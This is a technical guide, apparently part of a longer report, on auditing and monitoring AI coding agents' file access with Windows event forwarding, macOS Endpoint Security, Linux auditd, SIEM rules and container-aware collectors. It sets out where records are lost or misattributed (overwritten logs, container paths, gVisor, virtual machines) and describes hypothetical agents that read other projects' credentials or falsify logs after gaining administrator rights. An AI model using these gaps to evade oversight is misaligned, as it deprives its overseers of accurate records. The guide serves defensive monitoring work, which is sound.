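Windows logs event 1102 when someone clears the Security log. By default, a subscription covers only events that occur after the machine receives it, so it should be in place before the agent starts work.

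The delivery setting determines the delay. The default, "Normal", sends a batch after five events or 15 minutes. "Minimize Latency" waits at most 30 seconds, and "Minimize Bandwidth" waits up to six hours. "Minimize Latency" is the sensible choice for an agent that can change dozens of files in a minute.

The machine's own event log is the only buffer for events waiting to be forwarded. The collector stores a bookmark for each machine, so when a laptop reconnects after a weekend, forwarding resumes from that point. If Windows has overwritten events before forwarding them, they are lost, and Microsoft states that the collector receives no notice or sign of a gap. Missing record numbers are not reliable evidence of loss, because a subscription that selects only some events also leaves gaps in the numbering.

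According to Microsoft's *Best practice for configuring EventLog forwarding in Windows Server 2012 R2*, overwriting is likely to be a problem mainly on machines that produce many events, such as busy servers. Auditing an agent can make an ordinary workstation produce that many events, and the remedy is a larger log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows event logging and forwarding* (2025) includes a maximum log size of 2 GB among its settings, four times the largest size that IS Decisions suggests.

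An installed forwarder such as Elastic's Winlogbeat sends events without a Windows collector. After a restart, it continues from the last event it successfully published in each log, so it too relies on the log as a buffer. Elastic's *winlogbeat.reference.yml* also offers a disk queue, but Winlogbeat delays or discards new events once the queue reaches its maximum size. Any server between the forwarder and the SIEM needs a disk queue. If the server acknowledges events while holding them only in memory, a restart loses them because the forwarder won't resend acknowledged events.

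### macOS: the client's own path

Endpoint Security delivers events to a client but does not store them, so the client must do all the buffering and forwarding. Buyers of a commercial product should ask how many events it can hold while a Mac is offline and which ones it discards first.

osquery holds events in local tables until a scheduled query collects them. Its settings `events_max` and `events_expiry` limit the number and age of the stored rows. A query that runs too rarely will miss rows, even without a network fault. The Endpoint Security table in osquery's auditing guide holds process starts, not file opens, so it would show that the agent ran `cat` but not that `cat` opened credentials.env. For that, the organisation needs a client that stores open events. If it has turned Apple's old auditd back on, it has to convert the binary trails with `praudit` before most SIEMs can read them.

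### Joining and decoding Linux records

Red Hat's *Guide to writing well formed audit events* identifies the records of a Linux event by their host, timestamp and serial number. The host matters in a SIEM because two servers can produce the same timestamp and serial number.

Records of different events can be mixed together, and auditd does not guarantee their order. The program that joins the records of each event therefore has to keep a list of unfinished events. According to *auditd.conf(5)*, it can close an event when it receives an end-of-event record or a PROCTITLE record, or when the event is more than two seconds older than the events around it.

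It is better to do this on the machine than in the SIEM. linuxmanpag.es' *laurel-about(7)*, which documents an auditd plugin called laurel, points out that search-based log systems have only limited ability to join records. Laurel joins them first and writes each event as one line of JSON. For credentials.env, the line would look roughly like this, with most fields left out and line breaks added:

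```
{"ID":"1791368521.408:5127",
 "SYSCALL":{"syscall":257,"success":"yes","ppid":4180,"pid":4181,
            "uid":991,"exe":"/usr/bin/cat","key":"agent-shop"},
 "CWD":{"cwd":"/srv/shop"},
 "PATH":[{"name":"credentials.env","inode":393301}],
 "PROCTITLE":{"ARGV":["cat","credentials.env"]}}
```

Laurel has also decoded the command line here. The kernel writes text that a user can influence, such as a file name, in quotation marks, unless it contains a space or another special character. In that case, it writes the whole text in hexadecimal. A file called `my keys.txt` appears as `6D79206B6579732E747874`, so a search for "keys.txt" in the undecoded log would not find it. Red Hat explains that without this encoding, someone could choose a name that a careless parser would read as further fields, for instance to blame another account.

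A parser should not decode every value that looks hexadecimal, because some are not encoded text. The field `a2`, for example, holds a number in a SYSCALL record but text in an EXECVE record, which lists a program's arguments. *Kernel audit output is inconsistent, hard to parse*, a 2008 message on the Linux-audit mailing list, notes that an unquoted value may be encoded text or an ordinary word made of the letters a to f. Red Hat's *field dictionary* helps by listing which fields are encoded.

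Laurel can also label a process by the path of its program and pass the label on to child processes, which helps when an agent shares a developer's account. If Laurel labels the agent program, the label also appears on the `cat` and `chmod` processes that the agent starts, so the analyst does not have to trace each one back through its parents. This requires audit rules that record program starts, and the label does not reach a script that the system's scheduler runs later.

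### Combining Windows events and aligning clocks

On Windows, the parser has to combine several events into one action. It can combine the opening, use and closing of a handle (events 4656, 4663 and 4658) into one read if the machine, process ID, handle ID and times match. It can also combine events 4660 and 4663 into one deletion. If a program replaces config.yaml through a temporary file, the parser should report a single change, not a deletion. The SIEM should also keep the original events in case the parser combines the wrong ones.

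Combining records from different machines requires accurate clocks, so all machines should take their time from the same source. Linux audit records give the time in seconds in UTC, but `praudit` on a Mac prints local time, which the parser has to convert to UTC.

A SIEM should store both the time an event occurred and the time its record arrived. In osquery's sample record, the two times differ by nine seconds. With the default Windows delivery, they can differ by 15 minutes. A detection rule that runs every five minutes and searches only the last five minutes of event time would miss most of those late events. The search should cover a longer period than the longest normal delay, or select events by arrival time.

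### One schema for three systems

A common schema, such as the Elastic Common Schema (ECS), gives the same fact the same field name whichever system recorded it. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) has the same purpose but uses different names, such as `actor.user.name` for ECS's `user.name`. This table maps the three events for credentials.env to ECS. The macOS column uses the Endpoint Security event, and a dash means the event has no counterpart.

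| Field | Linux: openat | macOS: open | Windows: 4663 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `event.action` | opened-file | opened-file | opened-file |
| `event.outcome` | success | success (inferred) | success |
| `user.name` | agent-deploy | agent-deploy | agent-deploy |
| `user.id` | 991 | Numeric user ID | S-1-5-21-…-1007 |
| `process.pid` | 4181 | 4181 | 4180 (from 0x1054) |
| `process.executable` | /usr/bin/cat | /bin/cat | C:\Windows\System32\cmd.exe |
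| `process.parent.pid` | 4180 | Parent's number | – (3500 in event 4688) |
| `file.path` | /srv/shop/credentials.env | /Users/Shared/shop/credentials.env | C:\Shop\credentials.env |
| `file.inode` | 393301 | Inode number | – |
| `process.code_signature` | – | Signer and identifier | – |
| `tags` | agent-shop | – | – |
| Outside ECS: original login | auid (unset) | Audit user ID | – |
| Outside ECS: right actually used | – | – | Read data |
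| Outside ECS: count per event type | – | seq_num | – |

Records that use the shared names still differ in some ways. Event 4663 is labelled `opened-file`, but it shows that the process used its read right, not only that it opened the file. A rule that looks for `cat` would miss the Windows event, which records the shell as the process.

ECS fields from the kernel don't identify which accounts belong to AI agents. The organisation can keep a list of agent accounts with each one's owner and project folder, and the SIEM can add these details to each event as it arrives.

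### A detection rule for credentials files

An agent that repairs the shop needs the password in the shop's folder but has no obvious reason to read another project's. In words, the rule is: raise an alert when an agent account opens a credentials file outside the folders assigned to its task. In Elastic's event query language, a version for web-03 could be:

```
file where user.name == "agent-deploy"
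  and event.action == "opened-file"
  and file.path like ("*.env", "*/credentials*", "*/.ssh/id_*")
  and not file.path like "/srv/shop/*"
```

The query can only find events that Linux recorded, and the agent-shop rule covers nothing outside /srv/shop. These audit rules, placed after the existing ones, would record the agent's other reads in the places where the company keeps credentials:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv -F perm=r -F uid=agent-deploy -F key=agent-read
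-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/home -F perm=r -F uid=agent-deploy -F key=agent-read
```

On Windows, the corresponding folders need SACL entries for reading. Before turning on the alert, the team should compare the query with a few days of normal agent work. Some likely results, again invented, are:

| What the agent does | File opened | Alert? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the shop's database settings | /srv/shop/credentials.env | No | – |
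| Runs a program that uses Amazon's Python library | /home/agent-deploy/venv/…/botocore/credentials.py | Yes | No, the file is program code |
| Sends a change to the code server | /home/agent-deploy/.ssh/id_ed25519 | Yes | No, ssh needs the key |
| Builds a test copy of the shop | /home/agent-deploy/build/.env | Yes | No, the folder is part of the task |
| Searches all of /srv for the old database address | /srv/billing/credentials.env | Yes | Yes |

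In the last case, the agent may have meant no harm, but a search that prints matching lines could have sent the billing system's password to the model. Someone should check the output and probably restrict the agent's access. The false alarms disappear if the team adds the build folder to the permitted paths and appends two conditions:

```
  and not file.path like ("*.py", "*.pyc")
  and not (process.executable == "/usr/bin/ssh"
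           and file.path like "/home/agent-deploy/.ssh/*")
```

The exception for the key names both the program and the folder, so the query still raises an alert if `cat` opens the key. The team should also test a command that names a file without its folder. If the parser leaves `file.path` as just `credentials.env`, the query treats the shop's own file as one from outside the project.

This rule would not have raised an alert in the original example, because everything happened inside /srv/shop. It also does not cover passwords in files with ordinary names.

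A SIEM vendor's intrusion-detection rules need the same test. One Elastic rule is meant to detect Meterpreter, a remote-control program that attackers use, by finding a process that reads the machine's ID, its account list and its network routes. An agent diagnosing a network fault could have good reason to read all of these. The rule also requires a particular value in the open call, which makes a false alarm less likely but still possible.

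### Baselines for agents

Many SIEMs build a baseline of each account's normal behaviour and raise an alert when that behaviour changes. Time of day is a useful signal for employees. For example, an accountant who opens 3,000 files at three in the morning is worth investigating. An agent may do the same whenever a scheduled task starts or a colleague in another time zone sends a request. It may also be idle for a week and then run ten tasks at once. A baseline built on office hours would either trigger an alert each time or adjust until it accepted any hour and any volume.

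Shared accounts make this worse. If a developer's agent works at night under her account, the SIEM gradually starts treating night-time activity as normal for her and becomes less likely to detect an intruder who uses her password at night.

The folders an agent opens and the programs it starts are better signals than the time of day, because they depend more on its task. The share of its attempts that the system refuses is also a better signal. The SIEM should compare a deployment agent with its own earlier deployments, not with the engineers. An unusual hour still matters if no schedule, ticket or user request explains why the agent was running.

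Rare programs are a simple place to start. This query adapts one that Elastic uses to find unusual network connections, and lists the programs that opened files under the agent's account, rarest first:

```
FROM logs-*, auditbeat-*
| WHERE user.name == "agent-deploy" AND event.action == "opened-file"
| STATS opens = COUNT(*) BY process.executable
| SORT opens ASC
| LIMIT 100
```

The results will include unusual but harmless activity, since agents often try a new tool when the usual one fails. A new model version or a different set of tools can also suddenly change how the agent behaves, so the team should expect to rebuild the baseline after each update.

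### Protecting the copies

Sending records to the SIEM quickly is the main protection against an agent that obtains administrator rights and changes the log on its own machine. If the forwarder sends records only once a night, the agent can change up to a day's records before they leave the machine.

The copies also need separate permissions. The forwarder's account should be able to add records to the SIEM but not change or delete them, and the audited agent's account should have no access to the forwarder's password or key. If the company uses an AI agent to search the SIEM, that agent needs only read access. In a Windows domain, Event Forwarding by default encrypts the connection and has each side verify the other. On Linux, the administrator has to turn on both, as the example settings show.

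A planted change may go unnoticed for months, so records have to last at least that long. Microsoft suggests sending events both to a SIEM, which typically keeps them for months, and to a larger, slower store that keeps them for years. The agent-side logs should last just as long, because old file events are much harder to interpret without the prompts.

On Linux, *auditd.conf(5)* recommends that high-security environments keep the local audit log on its own disk partition, so that no other program can use up its space. This is good advice for any server with a coding agent, because the agent's builds and downloads can fill a disk. The manual also recommends keeping all old log files and emailing the administrator when space runs low. If the disk fills up, it advises these environments to halt the machine or switch it to single-user mode. Either would take the shop on web-03 offline, so a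 large partition and an early warning are preferable there.

### Alerts on lost events and silent hosts

A SIEM search that finds nothing may mean that the agent did nothing or that the records never arrived. These signals help to tell the difference:

| System | Signal | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | The `lost` counter rises | The kernel discarded records |
| Linux | A CONFIG_CHANGE record shows a new `audit_pid` | A different program now receives the audit events |
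| Windows | Event 1102 | Someone cleared the Security log |
| Windows | The collector lists a machine as Inactive | Neither events nor a heartbeat arrived in time |
| macOS | `seq_num` skips values | The client missed events |
| macOS | The event count in the table `osquery_events` stays at zero | osquery receives nothing, perhaps for lack of Full Disk Access |

The `lost` counter isn't forwarded by default, so a scheduled job should run `auditctl -s` and send the result. The CONFIG_CHANGE record is an ordinary audit event. Elastic's *Auditd Manager* includes a sample recorded when a collector connected, which lists the old and new process IDs. Such a record is normal after a planned restart, but one in the middle of an agent's task needs an explanation.

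A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends even when it has no events to report. On Linux, audisp-remote sends none by default, but Arch Linux's manual recommends turning heartbeats on, with an interval half as long as the receiving server's limit for idle connections. On Windows, the interval is one hour under the "Minimize Latency" delivery setting and six hours under "Minimize Bandwidth", according to Cribl's *Windows Event Forwarder Source*. An agent can finish many tasks in an hour, so the administrator may want to set a shorter interval with the `wecutil` program.

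A heartbeat tests the connection but not the audit rules, so a scheduled job under agent-deploy also opens a harmless file in the audited folder every hour. The SIEM raises an alert if the matching event does not arrive within the normal delay. A missing audit rule, a missing SACL entry, a stopped forwarder or a faulty parser would each trigger this alert. On Linux, this test can still succeed while the kernel ignores an agent that started under the default `never,task` rule, because that exemption lasts until the agent restarts. The team should therefore also check for file events from the agent's own process after each change to the audit configuration.

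## Auditing agents that run in containers

Many organisations run agents in containers, which limit the files and programs an agent can reach. On Linux, containers share the host's kernel, so the host's audit rules can cover an agent in a container. However, the resulting records don't identify the container.

### Namespaces but no container object

A Linux container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine. The kernel creates this view with namespaces. Lim, Stelea and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*, list eight types, three of which affect how an analyst reads a file event:

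- The mount namespace determines which files appear at which paths. The file `/etc/passwd` in a container is usually a different file from `/etc/passwd` on the host.
- The process (PID) namespace gives processes their own numbers, so process 57 in a container has another number on the host.
- The user namespace maps user IDs. An account that is root in the container can be an ordinary account on the host.

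A container normally also has a control group, which limits its memory and processor time. Docker and similar programs assemble these parts into a container, and an orchestrator such as Kubernetes does so across many machines. The kernel has no object that represents a container. Briggs (2019), in *RFC(V4): Audit Kernel Container IDs*, writes: "Containers are a userspace concept. The kernel knows nothing of them." Userspace means the programs outside the kernel, so only the container software records a container's name, image and owner.

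### One audit system for all containers

Audit has no namespace of its own, so every container on a machine shares the same rules, queue and audit daemon. According to *Understanding and Securing Linux Namespaces*, an article about a talk by Briggs, the daemon has to run in the host's initial user and PID namespaces. A suitably privileged program in another PID namespace can't run the daemon there, but Briggs explains in a reply to a November 2015 message that it can still send its own messages to the audit log.

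Paul Moore, who maintains the kernel's side of audit, said in 2016 that developers would not give audit a namespace "like other subsystems" but planned to make it aware of namespaces. Steve Grubb, who maintains the audit programs outside the kernel, quotes this statement and objects to it in *Regarding Auditd fails to start* (2016). He imagines a customer who rents a server that turns out to be a container. The customer needs the container's logs, and the payment-card industry's security standard requires access to them. Grubb concludes that audit must have namespaces in some form.

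His objection applies to agents in a cloud provider's containers, where only the provider can read the host's audit log. A customer would have to ask the provider for those records or use a service that gives it control of the whole machine. The objection doesn't apply to a company that owns the host, which benefits from keeping the log outside the container because an agent confined to the container can't change it.

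In 2018, Linux audit still had no container support. *"service auditd start" fails inside a container* (Grubb, 2018) includes a user's report that auditd installs in a Docker container but stops with "Operation not permitted" when it sends the kernel a status request. Grubb replies that auditd in a container can only collect logs sent by other systems, with `local_events=no` in its configuration. It can't receive events about the container or the host.

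In August 2026, developers were still adding namespace details to particular audit record types, which is consistent with Moore's plan. An administrator can test the restriction on a current kernel by running `auditctl -s` in a container that has the audit privileges and its own PID namespace. If the command fails, the collector has to use the host's PID namespace.

### The event for credentials.env from a container

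Suppose that the company moves the agent on web-03 into a container called shop-agent. The container software makes the host's folder /srv/shop available in the container as /workspace, and maps the container's user 1000 to user 101000 on the host. The agent again prints the password file with `cat`. Shortened, the event in the host's audit log might be:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791370210.117:6630): syscall=257 success=yes ppid=22871 pid=22904 auid=4294967295 uid=101000 comm="cat" exe="/usr/bin/cat" key="agent-shop"
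type=CWD msg=audit(1791370210.117:6630): cwd="/workspace"
type=PATH msg=audit(1791370210.117:6630): item=0 name="credentials.env" inode=393301 dev=08:01
```

The event combines numbers from the host with paths from the container:

| Fact | In the container | On the host | In the audit event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process number | 57 | 22904 | 22904 |
| User ID | 1000 | 101000 | 101000 |
| File | /workspace/credentials.env | /srv/shop/credentials.env | /workspace/credentials.env |
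| Container name | – | shop-agent, in Docker's records | – |

The inode and device numbers are the same as before the move, so they identify this as the shop's password file. The path alone could mislead an analyst or a detection rule. The SIEM query for credentials files excludes everything under /srv/shop, so it would raise a false alarm for the same file at /workspace/credentials.env. If another container had the billing system's folder mounted as /srv/shop, the query would fail to flag access to the billing system's passwords.

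The user ID in an audit event helps identify a container only if the container's user IDs map to distinct IDs on the host. Docker doesn't use a user namespace by default, so a process that runs as root in the container appears as root in the event, and the container's user 1000 has the same number as the host's user 1000, who may be a developer. Kubernetes can give each pod (a group of one or more containers) a separate range of host user IDs. An analyst with a saved list of those ranges can trace an event to a pod from the user ID alone.

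Rules that select agent-deploy by its number, 991, no longer match. The file rule for the container would need the mapped ID:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv/shop -F perm=rwa -F uid=101000 -F key=agent-shop
```

The audit login ID is unset, as it is for any agent that a system service starts.

### A watch that recorded nothing

The path in a file rule also depends on where the administrator loads the rule. In Grubb (2018), *audit watch rules and docker containers*, a user describes a privileged container that shares the host's PID, network and host-name namespaces. From inside the container, he set a watch on `/etc` for reads and writes, but no events appeared. The same watch worked when he set it from the host.

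The user suspected that the mount namespace was the cause. His listing of the namespaces supports this, because the container and the host have different mount namespaces but the same user and PID namespaces. The kernel looks up a rule's path in the mount namespace of the process that loads the rule, so `/etc` would have meant the container's own folder. He also tried `nsenter`, which runs a command in another process's namespaces, without success. The command he quotes doesn't select the mount namespace, so it probably still used the container's files. Grubb replied that container support was just being implemented and that there was no good way to make the watch work as the user expected, but he didn't confirm the cause.

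A rule loaded on the host for `/etc` covers the host's configuration, not the `/etc` that an agent changes in its container. The rule for `/srv/shop` should still match when the agent uses `/workspace`, because both paths lead to the same folder on the same disk. An administrator should load path rules from the host, then test them by opening a harmless file from inside the container.

Files in the container's image have no convenient host path, so a rule to record the agent's changes to them can filter by the mapped user ID instead of by folder. Such a rule should cover only failed opens, deletions and permission changes, to limit the number of events recorded.

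### The audit container identifier

Briggs proposed to supply the missing link between event and container by giving each container a number that the kernel would add to its audit events. In his 2019 design, he explains that administrators need to filter out unimportant events before they fill the queue, and that certification also requires this filtering. Some administrators also need to show that a particular container complied with a security policy, or to send its events to a separate audit daemon. Developers had considered using namespace numbers instead, but found them insufficient for efficient filtering, routing and tracking.

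The identifier would work in these steps:

1. The orchestrator creates the process that will become the first in the container.
2. Before that process starts any threads or children, the orchestrator writes a 64-bit number to `/proc/PID/audit_containerid`, where PID is the process's number.
3. The kernel checks that the orchestrator has the CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL privilege and logs the registration.
4. Every later child process inherits the number.
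5. The kernel adds a record with the number to each audit event from the container.
6. When the last process exits, the kernel logs the end of the container.

The number is only a label, so the orchestrator would still have to keep a list linking it to the container's name. An earlier draft used a 128-bit identifier, but Briggs returned to 64 bits because the number would be in every record, and a shorter one takes less space and is faster to compare. For nested containers, the event would list the whole chain of identifiers.

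Version 11 of the code, posted in January 2021, also let audit rules select a container. Briggs demonstrates this with a rule that has the condition `contid=123459` and a Perl command that creates a file in `/tmp`. The resulting event has the usual records and one more. For `cat` in shop-agent, with an invented identifier, the extra record might be:

```
type=CONTAINER_ID msg=audit(1791370210.117:6630): record=1 contid=7001
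```

On web-03, one such condition could replace the rules based on mapped user IDs, and it would keep working even if the agent became root in its container. *[PATCH ghak90 v11 01/11] audit* (Briggs, 2021) also includes a registration event that names the process receiving the number. An analyst could use this event to find when the container started and which program registered it.

The identifier needed changes to the kernel, the audit programs and the container software, and each change depended on the others. In *[PATCH ghak90 V6 00/10] audit*, a discussion of the sixth version, the container program CRI-O needed support in the audit programs to start using the identifier, but their maintainer would not merge that support until he was fairly sure the kernel developers would accept the patch.

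*Audit container ID patchset v11 comments* (Moore, 2021) reviews the eleventh version in October 2021, nine months after Briggs posted it. Moore had few comments on filtering events by container. Most of his criticism concerned how the code managed memory and locks. For example, the kernel released one object twice, and a process could send a signal to the audit daemon and exit before the daemon could identify it. He also asked Briggs to explain or remove the `record` field and to correct a permission check that didn't match its description. He didn't reject the idea, and he expected another revision.

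No revised version appears to have reached the main kernel, so administrators should plan to work without the identifier. They can check a particular machine for `/proc/self/audit_containerid`, although a later version could have used another name.

### The 2026 namespace records

A newer proposal would let some audit records include a namespace's type and identifying number. Salaün (2026) posted the first version in March as part of work on Landlock, a security module that programs can use to restrict themselves. Security modules are parts of the kernel that can allow or deny an action. Several of them share code for writing audit records, and the patch changes that code.

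The first version used an inode number, which the kernel can give to a new namespace after the old one has gone. In the second version, *[PATCH v2 2/9] security*, Salaün replaced it with a 64-bit identifier that the kernel never reuses. This matters for old logs, because an analyst who looks up a reused number could connect an agent's action to the wrong container. The third version, *[PATCH v3 03/12] security*, posted on 26 July 2026, would print the fields like this, with an invented identifier:

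```
namespace_type=0x20000 namespace_id=7421
```

Type 0x20000 is a mount namespace. If a security module blocks a process from creating a namespace, the identifier is 0 because the namespace doesn't exist yet.

Moore (2026), in *[PATCH v3 3/12] security*, accepted the first three patches of the series for staging on 11 August and planned to move them to his development branch after the next merge window, when the main kernel takes new code. On the kernel's usual schedule, they could appear in a release around the end of 2026 at the earliest.

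The patch changes only the records that security modules write about namespaces, not those for ordinary file events. The changed records can help show that an agent tried to create a namespace and was refused, but they won't identify the container that opened credentials.env.

### A collector on each node

Without a container identifier, the usual solution is to collect audit events on each node, as Kubernetes calls a machine that runs containers, and to add the container's name afterwards. The administrator can install auditd and a forwarder on the node in the normal way. If the organisation manages all its software through Kubernetes, it can use a DaemonSet, which runs one copy of a container on every node. In *Has anyone successfully enabled eventing framework*, a discussion among osquery users, one participant advises running such a collector as privileged and another advises sharing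 the host's PID namespace. In a Kubernetes configuration, these settings are:

```
spec:
  hostPID: true
  containers:
  - name: audit-collector
    securityContext:
      privileged: true
```

The advice is informal, but it agrees with what Briggs and Grubb say about the daemon. A collector in a privileged container can change almost anything on the node, so an attacker who takes it over controls every other container there. Installing the collector directly on the node avoids a privileged container but means managing it separately. Some cloud services allow neither privileged containers nor software installed on the node.

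The containers on a node also share the kernel's audit queue. If another team's container produces too many events that match the audit rules, the agent's events may be lost. Narrow rules for every container on the node are the best protection. An organisation can also reserve some nodes for agents.

### Finding the container's name

The collector can use a process's control group to find its container. Linux lists the group in `/proc/PID/cgroup`. For process 22904, the file might contain this line, with an invented and shortened container ID:

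```
0::/system.slice/docker-9f2c41d07ab3.scope
```

The collector takes the container ID from the path, looks up the container's name and image in Docker, and adds them to the event. On Kubernetes, it can also add the pod's name and labels, such as one identifying the team that owns the agent.

The collector does this lookup after the event, and `cat` may finish in a few milliseconds. If process 22904 has already exited, its file in `/proc` no longer exists. If the kernel has reused its process ID, the collector could add the wrong container's name. A collector can reduce these errors by looking up each process when it starts and caching the result. If a process exits before the lookup, the collector can use the parent's container and should mark that name as inferred.

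The lookup also has to happen while the container exists. An agent's container may last for only one task, and Docker can't return the name of a deleted container. If the SIEM receives only process IDs, an analyst probably won't be able to identify the container a week later.

### eBPF tools

A tool based on eBPF, the Linux facility for running small checked programs in the kernel, can read a process's control group when the process accesses a file, so it works even if the process exits before the collector checks it. Falco and Tetragon are open-source tools that use eBPF to monitor containers.

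These tools need high privileges too. *SafeBPF* (2024) notes that containers without special privileges often can't use eBPF because administrators don't grant untrusted containers the rights it requires. Researchers have also shown that a malicious eBPF program can sometimes pass the kernel's check and read arbitrary kernel memory. The monitoring tool should therefore run outside the agent's container, and the agent shouldn't have permission to load eBPF programs.

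*eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis, 2026) reviewed 54 studies of eBPF in security. It found that most of the systems hadn't been tested in production, few studies examined how several customers could safely share eBPF on one machine, and 52 didn't address the security weaknesses of eBPF itself. These gaps are a reason to test a product on the organisation's own nodes before relying on a research result.

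### saBPF: separate auditing for each container

Lim and colleagues built saBPF, an extension of eBPF that gives each container its own audit programs. saBPF comes closest to what Grubb asked for in 2016, although it doesn't use the kernel's audit subsystem.

saBPF uses the kernel's security hooks, the points in the code where security modules decide whether to allow an action. One hook runs when a process opens a file, for example, and another when it changes a file's attributes. Lim and colleagues prefer these hooks to system calls because another thread can change a call's arguments between the monitor's check and the kernel's use of them. At a security hook, the kernel's data about the file can't change in this way.

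An administrator attaches an audit program to both a hook and a control group. Suppose shop-agent's control group has a program on the file-open hook. When `cat` opens credentials.env, saBPF finds the control group of `cat`. It runs the programs attached to that group, then those attached to each parent group, up to the one that contains all processes. Shop-agent's program doesn't run when the billing system's container opens a file. A program attached to a pod's group covers every container in the pod.

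The researchers considered creating a new audit namespace instead, but decided against it because existing container software would have needed major changes and eBPF already used control groups for network filtering.

To test saBPF, they built a tool called ProvBPF, which records how information moves between processes and files. If a process reads a file in many small pieces, the tool combines the reads into one link between the two. They compared it with CamFlow, an earlier system with the same purpose that covers the whole machine. The tests ran on one computer with Linux 5.11.2:

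| Test | No auditing | ProvBPF | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and close a file | 1.80 µs | 2.62 µs (+46%) | 5.89 µs (+227%) |
| Create an empty file | 10.31 µs | 13.10 µs (+27%) | 21.20 µs (+106%) |
| Delete an empty file | 11.25 µs | 12.80 µs (+14%) | 23.35 µs (+108%) |
| Unpack the Linux source code | 6.52 s | 6.59 s (+1%) | 7.70 s (+18%) |
| Build Linux | 194.26 s | 203.70 s (+5%) | 232.01 s (+19%) |
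| Process many small files (Postmark) | 79.50 s | 92.50 s (+16%) | 113.00 s (+42%) |

In a second set of tests, on web servers, databases and similar programs, ProvBPF reduced performance by 0 to 11 per cent. The build and the small-file test are most like a coding agent's work. Opening a file takes longer when it is deep in a folder tree, because the kernel calls a permission hook for every folder in the path.

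Much of ProvBPF's advantage over CamFlow comes from deciding at compile time what to record, which leaves less to check at each event. The administrator therefore has to recompile the tool to change the policy. Lim and colleagues didn't compare ProvBPF's speed with auditd's, so their results don't show that it adds less overhead than a few narrow audit rules. They argue from the design, rather than from a test with several pods, that auditing one pod doesn't slow the others.

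In the paper's Kubernetes example, ProvBPF and an intrusion-detection program run in a sidecar, a second container in the same pod as the application. A team could then audit its own agent without receiving records from other teams' containers. Whoever runs the node must still grant the sidecar privileges.

The main obstacle to using saBPF is that it requires a modified kernel. The paper criticises earlier systems for the same requirement, because cloud providers often forbid kernel changes. Linux 6.0 later added a standard way to attach eBPF programs to security hooks for a single control group, so a new tool could target its auditing in a similar way without saBPF's main kernel change.

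### Virtual machines and gVisor

If an agent runs in a virtual machine, the guest kernel handles its file calls. The host's kernel handles only the virtual machine's reads and writes to a disk image, a file that holds the guest file system. An audit rule on the host can record that the program running the virtual machine opened the image, but not that `cat` opened credentials.env, so the collector has to run in the guest. This also applies to products such as Kata Containers, which Kubernetes manages as containers but which run each pod in a small virtual machine. Their guest kernels may lack audit support, so an administrator should check for it before choosing such a product.

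An agent that gains control of the guest kernel can stop audit logging in the guest or falsify the records, whereas an agent in an ordinary container would first have to break out to the host. The guest should therefore send its audit records to a system outside it immediately.

When a program in the guest reads a file in a folder shared with the host, the guest and the host each record part of the access. The guest's event identifies the program that read the file, such as `cat`, while the host's event identifies the file-sharing program that opened the file for the guest. The host's event is still useful because the agent can't easily change it.

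gVisor, a sandbox from Google, runs a program called the Sentry between the agent and the host's kernel. The Sentry handles most Linux system calls itself. When the agent opens a file from a host folder, the Sentry or a helper process opens it on the host, so the host's audit event contains the name of a gVisor program instead of `cat`. Files that exist only in the sandbox may not appear in the host's log at all. For a full record, the organisation has to turn on gVisor's own runtime monitoring, which sends events from the Sentry to a collector on the host.

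### Containers on macOS and Windows

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so Docker Desktop runs them in a Linux virtual machine on macOS and Windows. Apple's `container` tool starts a separate virtual machine for each container. A Linux collector has to run inside the virtual machine, and a setting such as `hostPID` refers to the virtual machine, not the computer it runs on.

Developers usually share their project folder with the container. When the agent edits config.yaml there, an Endpoint Security client on the Mac or the Security log on Windows can record the access, but the record names the file-sharing program and often the developer's account. A security team that monitors only the laptop's operating system would see which shared files changed, but every change would appear to come from the same program. The team would have no record of files the agent opened elsewhere in the container.

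Windows containers, which run Windows programs, have two forms of isolation. With process isolation, containers share the host's Windows kernel, so the collector belongs on the host. Their programs normally run as ContainerUser or ContainerAdministrator, so a SACL entry for agent-deploy won't match them. These accounts have the same security identifiers in every container, so the identifier doesn't distinguish one container from another. The administrator should open a test file from the container and check whether the host's log contains the event and, if so, which path and account it lists. With Hyper-V isolation, each container has its own Windows kernel in a small virtual machine, so file events have to come from inside that virtual machine.

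| Where the agent runs | What handles its file calls | Where the collector has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Linux container on a Linux host | The host's kernel | On the host |
| Virtual machine, including Kata Containers | The guest's kernel | In the guest |
| gVisor | The Sentry | On the host, connected to gVisor's monitoring |
| Linux container on macOS or Windows | The Linux kernel in a virtual machine | In that virtual machine |
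| Windows container with process isolation | The host's Windows kernel | On the host |
| Windows container with Hyper-V isolation | The container's own Windows kernel | In the container's virtual machine |

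## Measured cost and loss of records

Auditing slows programs down and can lose records under heavy load. Researchers have measured both effects on Linux, mostly using much broader audit rules than an organisation would need to monitor one agent.

### The eAudit study

The most detailed test of auditd is in *eAudit*, a paper by Sekar, Kimm and Aich for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They logged 80 system calls for all processes so that the record would be complete enough to trace an attack through every program and file it touched. These calls included each read and write of data, which the file rules on web-03 leave out.

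The test machine had a dual-core laptop processor and 8 GB of memory. There were two benchmarks: Postmark, which imitates a mail server that handles many small files, and shbm, a script that repeatedly starts the small program `echo`. The researchers knew how many system calls each benchmark makes, so they could calculate how many were missing from the logs. They tried every setting that affects performance and kept the best ones.

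auditd lost nothing, but Postmark ran about 8 times slower and the script about 5 times slower. sysdig, an open-source monitoring tool, lost events instead. It recorded everything only after the researchers had added enough pauses to make the benchmarks run about 3 times slower. They also tested ProvBPF and CamFlow, the two research tools that Lim and colleagues compared:

| Tool | Events lost from Postmark at full speed | Slowdown needed for a complete record |
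|---|---|---|
| auditd | None | About 8 times, caused by auditd itself |
| sysdig | Some | About 3 times, from added pauses |
| CamFlow | About 66% | About 16 times, from added pauses |
| ProvBPF | About 98% | More than about 100 times |

The last row casts doubt on the low overhead that Lim and colleagues measured for ProvBPF (16% on Postmark). Sekar and colleagues ran ProvBPF in a virtual machine on the laptop, so it may have dropped more events there than on Lim's computer. But they also found that CamFlow's published overhead roughly matched their own runs in which it dropped most events, so a low overhead figure means little unless the same test also counts dropped events.

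### Slowdown or loss

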